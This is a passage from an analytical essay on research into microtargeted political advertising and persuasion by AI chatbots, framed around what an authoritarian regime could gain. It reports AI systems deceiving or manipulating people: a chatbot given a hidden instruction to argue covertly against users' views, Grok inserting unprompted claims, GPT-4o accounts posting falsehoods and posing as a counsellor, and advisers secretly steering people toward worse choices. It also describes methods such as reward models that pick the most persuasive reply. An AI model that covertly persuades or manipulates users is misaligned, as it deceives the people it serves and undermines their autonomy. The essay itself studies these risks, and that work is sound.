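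In 2018 Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected that Facebook's own software might have caused part of the difference. Facebook auctions each ad space, and an ad does better in the auction if the software expects that user to respond to it. If the extraverted ad did well with younger women in the first few hours, the software would show it to more young women, and the two ads would reach different people even within the same audience. Braun (2024) explains in *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* that a researcher cannot then separate the effect of the ad from the effect of the software that chose its viewers. Matz and colleagues conceded in their *Reply to Eckles et al* that this could threaten field studies in general but argued that it was unlikely to explain their own results.

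The problem has turned out to be common. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for Facebook's owner, Meta, examined 181,890 tests of competing ads. They compared each version's audience on 86 characteristics, and 22 per cent of the differences were larger than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful gap. In tests that compared showing an ad with showing none, only 0.16 per cent were that large. The imbalance disappeared in 20 tests whose advertisers had given every version identical, tightly restricted settings. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) describes a similar precaution, telling the platform to reach as many people as possible instead of seeking out those most likely to respond. These findings don't show how much uneven delivery distorted the 2017 results,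 but they make the original objection more serious than the reply suggested.

### Tailoring against the best single message

Even with perfectly random delivery, comparing matched ads with mismatched ones would overstate the value of tailoring. Without personal data, a sensible campaign would send everyone the message that worked best overall, so the fair comparison is with that message.

Suppose that a campaign for a new railway has two messages, and that half the voters are commuters and half are pensioners. The table shows how many percentage points each message adds to support:

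| Message | Commuters | Pensioners | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter journeys | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Cleaner air | 3 | 5 | 4 |

If each group gets the message that suits it, support rises by (8 + 5) / 2 = 6.5 points. With the messages swapped, it rises by 3.5 points, so tailoring looks 86 per cent better. Choosing a message at random for each voter gives 5 points, and tailoring looks 30 per cent better. But sending everyone "shorter journeys" gives 6 points, so the real gain from tailoring is half a point, or 8 per cent. In general, the gain is

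average of each group's best result − result of the best single message for everyone.

This is zero whenever the same message works best in every group, however much more strongly some groups respond to it.

The gain from tailoring also depends on putting people in the right groups. If the railway campaign misclassifies a share *q* of each group, tailoring yields 6.5 − 3*q* points. If it misclassifies more than one voter in six, it would do better to broadcast "shorter journeys" to everyone. The personality estimates that Cambridge Analytica bought could therefore have made its advertising less effective.

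The figures that Matz and colleagues published allow a rough version of this comparison. If the two audiences for beauty products were the same size, showing everyone the introverted ads would have produced 13.6 purchases per 100,000 people. Matching produced 15.1, which is a gain of 11 per cent instead of 54. Even this gain is uncertain, because it depends on extraverts making 117 purchases after the extraverted ads and 90 after the introverted ones, a gap that could be due to chance. For the crossword app, matching did about 4 per cent worse than showing everyone the ad for people low in openness, which had slightly more success even with people high in openness. (Picking the best ad after seeing the results flatters it a little, so the true figures may be kinder to tailoring.)

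The third campaign was for a puzzle game whose existing audience was fairly introverted. The researchers replaced the company's excitable slogan with "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?", and installs per person reached rose by 15 per cent. This may show that knowing an audience's personality helps a company write a better ad, but the campaign did not vary the message between groups.

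Campaigns can also look for a strong general message, without using personal files, by testing several on a sample of voters. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, collected 146 such tests by 51 American campaigns, covering 617 ads and more than 500,000 respondents. Campaign staff probably need these tests. Stafford argues in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that people are bad at setting aside their own reaction to an ad when they judge its effect on people unlike them.

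### Three studies that seem to disagree

The strongest evidence in favour of tailored political ads comes from *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023). The researchers first showed more than 23,000 Americans either basic information or one of many video ads about an immigration bill or a universal basic income. They trained a model on the responses to predict which ad would work best on which kind of person. They then showed more than 5,000 new participants basic information, a random ad, the ad the model chose for them, or the best single ad from the first stage, which is the right comparison for a tailored ad.

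Choosing each person's ad by one characteristic, such as party affiliation, could be 70 per cent more effective than showing everyone the best single ad. Using up to four characteristics brought no extra benefit. The gain also varied considerably between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment on a less common type of campaign. David Rand, one of the researchers, said targeting is "clearly not mind control".

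*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no gain from tailoring messages to individuals. Participants gave details such as their age and party, and GPT-4 wrote a message of about 200 words on the spot to persuade them on one of four political issues. Messages tailored to a person's real details raised support by 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.2 for untailored messages and 3.1 for messages tailored to the wrong details. The difference between the first two figures could be due to chance, but on two of the four issues the tailored messages did significantly worse. Giving GPT-4 more details about the person made no significant difference.

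Simchon and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about tailoring with AI. They took real political ads from Facebook and had language models rewrite each one for people high or low in openness. British participants found an ad slightly more persuasive when it suited their level of openness. The effect was less than half as large for ads rewritten by ChatGPT as for the original ads. For ads rewritten by GPT-3, an older model, it was not quite statistically significant.

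Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. Simchon and colleagues compared ads that fitted a person well with ads that fitted badly, but did not test tailored ads against the best single ad. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, correctly tailored messages had an effect about 55 per cent larger than wrongly tailored ones, although this difference could be due to chance. If they had made only that comparison, their results would have looked much more favourable to tailoring.

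The studies also measured different things. Simchon and colleagues asked people how persuasive an ad was, whereas the other two studies measured support for a policy. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* warns that making people view a message more favourably does not necessarily change their attitudes. This caveat applies to a simulation by Simchon and colleagues in which matching would "persuade" an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000. Their ratings of the ad would rise above the middle of a five-point scale, but they might not change their vote.

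Neither point explains why Tappin and colleagues found a gain over the best single message when Hackenburg and Margetts did not. The most likely reason is that Tappin and colleagues chose messages using data on how thousands of people had responded to each ad, while Hackenburg and Margetts relied on GPT-4's predictions of what would appeal to, say, an older religious Democrat. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4's messages may have relied on stereotypes that put people off. If so, a regime would tailor messages more effectively by running experiments on its population than by asking a chatbot to write them from people's files.

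Teeny and Matz offered another explanation, that demographic facts are too crude and rich psychological data would have worked better. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answered that facts such as party and age strongly shape political attitudes and are what campaigns can actually obtain. They agreed that future models or richer data might produce a gain. But Teeny and Matz's own evidence has the same weakness as the 2017 study. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, for example, the more extraverted people were, the more they said they would pay for an iPhone after seeing an ad written for extraverts. This shows that the ad suited them, but not that a company with an ad for each personality would sell more phones than one with a single excellent ad.

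### Tailored ads by newer language models

Results from 2025 and 2026 are still mixed. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) reports that AI-written messages moved political attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and found no evidence that microtargeted messages worked better than a single generic one. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (2026) describes a test of messages about smartwatches and flu vaccines tailored to various traits. Only the vaccine messages written for conscientious people appealed significantly more to their intended audience.

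Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured actual donations, although from a bonus of only ten cents. Participants could split the bonus between themselves and six cancer charities after reading a post from each. GPT-4.5 or human writers tailored some posts to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity. In the first experiment, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones. In the second, which used the same AI posts but new human writers, each tailored post received an average of 13.7 per cent of the bonus and each generic post 11.1 per cent. Readers still rated the AI's tailored and generic posts as equally persuasive, and rated its posts lower when they were tailored to someone unlike them.

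The more consistent finding is that AI writes good ads for a general audience. In both donation experiments, AI posts raised more money than human ones. Meguellati and colleagues found that people liked personality-tailored ads by AI and by human experts about equally. When the ads used general techniques such as appeals to authority or scarcity, people preferred the AI's version 59 per cent of the time.

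Telling people that an ad is tailored to them may not protect them. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) added pop-up warnings to political ads in three experiments, but the microtargeted ads kept a persuasive advantage. But an advertiser who has guessed that someone is open-minded is much less alarming than a government that has read their messages. In Guo and Kostka's experiment in China, people approved less of surveillance that tracked them individually.

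There are also still few studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most experiments on AI persuasion use generic messages. Those that test tailoring have mostly relied on broad traits such as age, party or openness. They have not tested threats, favours or the private weaknesses that the Stasi looked for. A message about a son's university place might have a much larger personalisation effect than one written for extraverts, but testing this would raise ethical problems.

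### How much political advertising changes

A large percentage gain in an ad's effect matters little if the effect is tiny to begin with. *Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) sums up political science research as finding that political ads have small and uniform effects. In 59 experiments published by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck in 2020, the average presidential campaign ad changed a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It changed voting intentions by about 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If tailoring made such an ad 70 per cent more effective, it would sway about one more person in 200. And if ads affect everyone in much the same way, the best ad overall will usually also be the best for each group, so tailoring can add little.

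Even long campaigns have small effects on whether people vote. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) evaluated an $8.9 million online campaign that showed ads against Donald Trump to persuadable voters for eight months before the 2020 US election. The campaign had no detectable effect on overall turnout. Turnout rose by about 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by about 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump, although the second figure could easily be due to chance.

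The AI messages in the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts had larger effects than this, but they concerned issues such as sanctions on China, about which many people have weaker views than about a presidential candidate. Participants were also paid to read the message and gave their opinions straight afterwards. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier studies rarely compared AI directly with real campaign ads, so the difference may be due more to the issues and the setting than to AI. In an authoritarian state, effects might be larger because no opposition can advertise in reply, or smaller because people distrust whatever the government sends them.

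Rand also points out that political campaigns get much worse feedback than companies. A company that sells widgets on Facebook learns who bought one and can keep improving its targeting, but a campaign rarely gets reliable information about how people voted or what they think. A regime would get feedback like a company's if it wanted people to do something it could observe, such as pay a fine or install an app. Its feedback on attempts to change people's opinions would be even worse than a campaign's because of the dictator's information problem.

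## Persuasion by chatbots in survey experiments

A chatbot can find out what puts people off an argument by talking to them, whereas an advertiser has to guess. Researchers have mostly measured how persuasive this makes chatbots through survey experiments. They pay people to answer questions online and randomly assign some of them to talk with a chatbot that argues for a particular view. These conditions favour the chatbot, because participants are paid to read what it writes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one such conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, but covert persuasion in everyday use had little effect.

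### Nine minutes of argument

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind, which tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and covered 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot instructed to persuade them of it, and then rated it again. The researchers compared these final ratings with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 10 points therefore means that participants' agreement with the chatbot's position was, on average, 10 points higher than it would have been without the persuasive conversation.

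The average effect was 9.4 points. Participants needed only two exchanges to be paid, but the average conversation had seven and lasted nine minutes. In one of the experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o remained after a month. At that rate, a nine-point shift would shrink to between three and four points.

A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more. A conversation gives the chatbot room to make more arguments, so the gain may not come from adapting to the listener. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a single generic one.

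Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a chatbot using the best combination of everything they tried would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start. This is a large change for a few minutes of text, but much less than the brainwashing that Amodei fears. Someone who began at 20 out of 100 and moved by 26.5 points would end at 46.5, still slightly opposed.

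### What made some chatbots more persuasive

Larger models were only moderately more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a 1.6-point increase in persuasion. Post-training, which further trains a finished model to change how it behaves, could matter more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although both were about the same size.

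The researchers tried two kinds of post-training themselves. First, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, which made no significant difference. Second, they used 56,283 conversations to train a separate "reward model" to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of freely available models. A small version of Meta's Llama went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

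A government without a leading AI company could therefore build a fairly persuasive chatbot from free software. But it would still need honest ratings to train the reward model, and the dictator's information problem would make those hard to get.

The prompt also affected how persuasive the chatbots were. A chatbot told only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinions by 8.3 points, and one told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. The basic instruction to be persuasive worked better than two techniques that depend heavily on the listener: moral reframing, which means arguing from the other person's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on a sympathetic exchange of personal experiences.

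Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that chatbots persuade mainly by making many factual claims. Across the eight prompting strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for an estimated 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion across all conditions. The correlation between claims and persuasion across strategies is very uncertain because there were only eight (0.76, with a plausible range from 0.05 to 0.99), but reward models that made chatbots more persuasive also made them use more claims.

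The more persuasive chatbots were usually less accurate. Overall, 81 per cent of claims were more accurate than not. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. *How do AI models persuade?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests that chatbots run out of reliable facts and start using weaker material.

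Falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. A propaganda ministry might therefore gain little by having its chatbot lie more often, but it could still choose which facts to leave out. David Rand, who worked on the study, said in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". Omissions would be harder to notice in a country with a censored press.

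### Three ways of personalising a conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether chatbots became more persuasive when they had information about the participant. They used three methods:

1. **In the prompt.** Before the conversation, the chatbot received the person's initial rating and their own written explanation of it.
2. **In the training conversations.** The researchers trained models on earlier conversations together with those participants' ratings, explanations and nine other details, such as age, gender, ideology and party.
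3. **In the choice of reply.** The reward model had all this information both when it learned what persuaded people and when it picked a reply for a new person.

Taking the three methods together, the personalisation effect was 0.43 points, with a plausible range from 0.22 to 0.64. It never exceeded one point for any method in any experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues give the effect without personalisation as 8.5 points, so the information made the chatbots about 5 per cent more persuasive. Other changes usually achieved more:

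| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| A reward model, with freely available models | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A reward model, with commercial models | 0.6 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

Crude data is unlikely to explain the result, because the chatbots often knew what the person thought about the exact issue and why, which is much more useful than knowing their age and party. The third method, like the one that worked for Tappin and colleagues with video advertisements, learned from thousands of people's actual responses. Its relative gain was much smaller, so running experiments on a population may not be enough to make tailoring worthwhile.

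However, every chatbot in the study could respond to what the participant wrote, whether or not it had a file on them. The 0.43 points therefore measure the effect of knowing about someone in advance, not of adapting to them during the conversation. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, chatbots that asked about people's circumstances or replied directly to their points tended to change attitudes more. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because these things are easier to do with someone who is already receptive. But if adapting during the conversation does make chatbots more persuasive, a regime could get most of the benefit of tailoring without a model of each citizen.

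Tailoring can also make a chatbot less persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, had 407 people decide whether to approve a budget that experts recommended for an imaginary flood barrier. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then gave everyone the same counterarguments. For some participants it explained them with analogies from the person's job, studies or hobbies, and for some it added praise and emojis. The plain, neutral version persuaded people most. Adding either the analogies or the praise and emojis made the assistant less persuasive, but adding both brought persuasion back to roughly the original level. The experiment tested superficial tailoring, because the arguments stayed the same.

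### The 81 per cent figure

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of agreement by 81.2 per cent. In the experiment, 900 people debated subjects such as school uniforms for about ten minutes, against either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

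The comparison group for the 81.2 per cent was people who debated another human with no personal data. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. If someone had a 50 per cent chance of reaching a given level of agreement after debating a human, an 81.2 per cent increase in the odds would raise that chance to 64 per cent. The results for each type of opponent were:

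| Opponent | Change in odds, compared with a human without personal data | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The first row combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 personal data. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the effect of personalisation. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant, but it contained a calculation error, which *Author Correction* (2026) fixed in September of that year. The odds were 48.7 per cent higher with personal data, but the plausible range runs from 2.9 per cent lower to 127.6 per cent higher, so the data might have helped a great deal or not at all.

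After the correction, the two studies hardly conflict. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates for each type of opponent, far too few to detect a gain as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found. The debate format may also have given personal data more influence. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it could not present many facts, and choosing the right argument may matter more when there is room for only one. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

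### Chatbots in real election campaigns

People may hold their views more firmly when they are about to vote. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested this before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Participants exchanged a few rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. In the American experiment, which had more than 2,300 participants, the chatbot tailored its arguments to each person's stated political preferences, according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

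A summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports shifts of about 10 points on a 100-point scale in both Canada and Poland, but only about 2.9 points in the United States. About a third of the American effect remained after roughly six weeks. Americans may have been harder to persuade because they had been hearing about Donald Trump for years. If so, a chatbot would probably change opinions of a long-serving ruler less than opinions of a new policy.

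Some participants changed their stated vote. In Canada, the share who said they would vote for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre rose by 7.2 percentage points after a conversation with a chatbot that supported him. It rose by only 2.5 points when the chatbot was told to avoid facts and evidence.

The same summary reports that removing facts cut the shift in candidate preference by more than half in Canada and by about 78 per cent in Poland, while removing personalisation made no significant difference. Personalisation appeared to be one of the best predictors of persuasion in an exploratory analysis of the transcripts, but the experiment is better evidence because the researchers controlled whether the chatbot personalised its arguments.

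### Chatbots against human persuaders

A chatbot that is only as persuasive as a person can still be useful to a regime, because it can do the work of minders whom the state could never afford to hire. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI). The studies varied widely, and the models they tested are now old. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

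Newer chatbots have a clear advantage over people in written conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), chatbots shifted opinions by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary participants, 7.2 for the winners of a persuasion tournament and 8.3 for elite competitive debaters. The debaters included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In a related experiment, chatbots were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

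The debaters then spent eight hours studying their past conversations and practising against the AI that had beaten them, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. They matched it only when the researchers made the chatbot write as slowly and briefly as a human. The debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds to write them, while the chatbot had produced 294 words almost immediately.

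These results indicate that a government could afford one part of tailored control, the persuasive conversation. Even when limited to a human's typing speed, the chatbot was as persuasive as debaters whom almost no government could hire in the thousands, let alone assign to every citizen. But a government would also need to get people to talk to the chatbot, and the researchers in these experiments paid participants to do so.

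### Which models researchers have tested

The newest models in the 2025 *Science* study were GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks* covered seven somewhat newer ones in two experiments with 19,145 Americans, on the minimum wage and on university fees for illegal immigrants. In the second experiment, in November 2025, the share of participants who took the chatbot's side rose by these amounts:

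| Model | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 |

These figures count people who switched sides, so they can't be compared with average shifts on a 100-point scale. Their uncertainty ranges overlap, but the order was the same on both issues. In the first experiment, the slightly older models were also more persuasive than a real campaign video about immigration (20.3 points versus 13.5). The video lasted at most a minute, while the typical conversation had seven turns.

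The benchmark casts some doubt on the idea that persuasion always depends on facts. Telling the models to use facts and evidence made Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points. Without that instruction, GPT-5 often urged people to do something specific, such as contacting a politician. Conversations with such appeals changed attitudes most, but this may be because GPT-5 made more of them to people it had already persuaded.

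The study of elite debaters included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Its chatbots moved opinions by 13 or 14 points, compared with an average of 10.6 for the 2025 chatbots with the same kind of factual instruction. The comparison is rough because the debaters chose issues they thought would be easy to argue. The results suggest that persuasion has improved, but much more slowly than many other language model abilities. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026.

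### Signing a petition and staying at home

Most of these studies measured opinions, but a ruler who fears protest cares more about what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real petitions. The participants were 14,779 British adults, and the eight petitions covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to visit a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the average conversation lasted seven minutes.

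In the first experiment, people who had discussed the petition with a chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than people who had discussed a neutral subject with one. In the second, which used strategies designed to encourage action, the difference was 19.7 points, but attitudes towards the petition moved by only 0.15 standard deviations.

Versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes more did not consistently produce more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, and neither differs reliably from zero. With so few versions to compare, a moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected.

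Other results from the same experiments make it more likely that the difference between attitudes and action is real. Instructing the chatbot to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it was the least effective of the eight instructions at producing signatures, adding 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and letting the chatbot combine all the strategies added 23.7. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

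This is encouraging for a ruler who wants supporters to do more, such as attend a rally or report a neighbour. It is much weaker evidence that chatbots could keep opponents at home, which nobody has tested. Participants signed a petition alone, within minutes of the conversation and at almost no risk. People take hours or days to decide, often with friends, whether to join a protest, and they may be arrested if they go.

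If the pattern did carry over, the chatbot would work best on people who already had some wish to stay at home. A student who sympathises with the protesters but worries about exams might need little persuading, while a committed organiser would be much harder to convince. The ruler would gain nothing from persuading people who would have stayed away anyway, so the effect would depend on how many likely protesters were still undecided.

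The closest evidence comes from Lin and colleagues, who asked Americans how likely they were to vote. Talking with a chatbot that backed their own candidate raised their stated likelihood by 2.6 points among Trump's supporters and 2.4 points among Kamala Harris's. Talking with one that backed the other candidate had no significant effect on either group, although the typical participant had begun by saying that they were 100 per cent likely to vote, which left plenty of room for the figure to fall. But voting is a habit and a duty for many people, and a chatbot might more easily discourage people from doing something dangerous.

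The Polish experiment offers weak evidence that tailoring could matter more for action than for opinion. Supporters of the liberal candidate Rafał Trzaskowski became 4.4 points more likely to say they would vote after talking with a personalised chatbot that argued for him, and this gain disappeared when the chatbot did not personalise its arguments. The pattern did not appear among supporters of his opponent, Karol Nawrocki, so it may well be due to chance. The petition experiments did not compare chatbots with and without personal data.

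### What happens when people are suspicious

Most citizens of a dictatorship would have good reason to distrust a government-controlled chatbot. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested a milder kind of distrust on 2,144 Americans. Each participant held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1, instructed to remain truthful, then tried to change their minds in three rounds of conversation.

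Some participants first read a message saying that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. In its stronger form, the message also linked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party and showed him with one of its politicians. The message cut persuasion by 28 per cent (plausible range 16 to 40 per cent), and the share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34 to 22 per cent. Participants who had seen the stronger form wrote more and argued harder in the conversation.

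Warnings can reduce persuasion by chatbots without mentioning political bias. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people that chatbots can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, which used GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.5, warnings reduced persuasion by about 48 per cent. Telling people which way the chatbot would argue gave no significant extra protection.

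A regime would be unlikely to print such warnings, but dissidents and foreign broadcasters could spread them. The chatbots kept at least half of their effect on people who had read a warning. According to Nature Asia, participants in the election experiments also knew the AI would try to persuade them. Suspicion therefore reduces a chatbot's effect but doesn't eliminate it, at least among people who have nothing to fear from whoever runs it.

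Fear could change the result in ways these experiments cannot measure. Citizens who believed the police were reading the conversation might refuse to engage, or pretend to agree after the first reply. A government that wanted to avoid both reactions would have reason to hide its arguments in an assistant people already used for recipes, homework and work emails.

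## Eight weeks of covert persuasion in everyday use

An assistant that hides its arguments has to wait for a conversation in which they fit. The political scientists Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested how well this works in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, using a field experiment, a randomised study carried out during people's ordinary activity over time. They were concerned with companies rather than governments. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok had started inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and a company might do something similar more subtly, without anyone noticing.

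### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

The researchers built a chatbot service with the usual features, such as web search and voice conversations, and ran it on models from DeepSeek and Anthropic. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the service by doing paid tasks such as planning a trip. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

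In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The chatbot was allowed to raise the subject at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only if the conversation already touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation.

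A control group of 1,106 people used the chatbot without the instruction. The other 632 did the same, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end, as in an ordinary survey experiment. Everyone earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to many everyday subjects, which gave the chatbot a good chance of changing opinions. In a separate test that required people to discuss basic income, both models changed opinions a great deal, by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations.

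### A tenth of the effect of one open conversation

The covert chatbot had very little effect:

| Shift towards the chatbot's side | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| On a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| In support for paying every adult $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

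The covert effect of 0.034 is barely distinguishable from zero, and the one-point change in support is indistinguishable from it. On a five-point scale, eight weeks of covert persuasion had about the same effect as the average presidential campaign ad has on a candidate's rating. Weekly surveys during the experiment showed no reliable effect at any point and no sign of one building up.

Many people in the covert group never received the message. After five weeks, only a third had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60 per cent. Overall, the chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

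### Receiving a message and accepting it

To be persuaded, a person has to receive a message and then accept it. The experiment makes it possible to estimate roughly how much went wrong at each step. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. (This is lower than 60 per cent because some mentions of basic income did not argue for that side.) If those arguments had worked as well as the open conversation, the average effect across the whole group would have been

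0.36 × 0.51 = 0.18 standard deviations.

The actual effect was less than a fifth of that. Poor delivery therefore roughly halved the effect, and the arguments that were delivered were weak, which reduced it by a further factor of about five.

The second failure was also partly due to how little of the argument participants encountered. People who received any argument for the intended side did so in fewer than three conversations on average, and the sentences naming basic income typically came to 54 words per conversation. That is about 150 words in eight weeks, compared with 212 in the single open conversation.

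More exposure did not produce a larger effect. The researchers used each person's first four weeks of conversations to predict how many openings they would give the chatbot to persuade them. The third of people with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions did not move any further. Both numbers are small, so this is weak evidence about what 50 such conversations would do.

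The effect of the remarks may also have faded quickly. It was about 0.10 standard deviations among people whose conversations gave the chatbot an opening in the day before the final survey, but only 0.06 among those with an opening in the previous week. These people were not randomly selected, so the comparison is only suggestive.

An earlier test on the same service shows that a hidden instruction can shift users' opinions even when someone else chooses the topic. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It secretly argued to some of them that social media is good for mental health, and gave the rest a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. By nine weeks the effect had nearly disappeared.

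Other studies have found large effects when people wanted advice on the question being tested. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people an AI adviser for decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), these advisers shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions, and more than three quarters of participants still called them helpful. But few people have strong feelings about fitness trackers, and someone who asks which one to buy is already prepared to accept the answer.

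*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts written by GPT-4o on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts seem to have changed more minds than about 98 per cent of human users. They posted falsehoods freely, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. However, their readers had asked for counterarguments, and few citizens ask their government for them.

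### What the users noticed

Even this restrained chatbot made people slightly suspicious. Compared with the control group, the covert group was more likely to say that the service was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each difference was about 0.12 standard deviations, or a little over a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. But they trusted the service as much as other participants did and sent about as many messages during the eight weeks.

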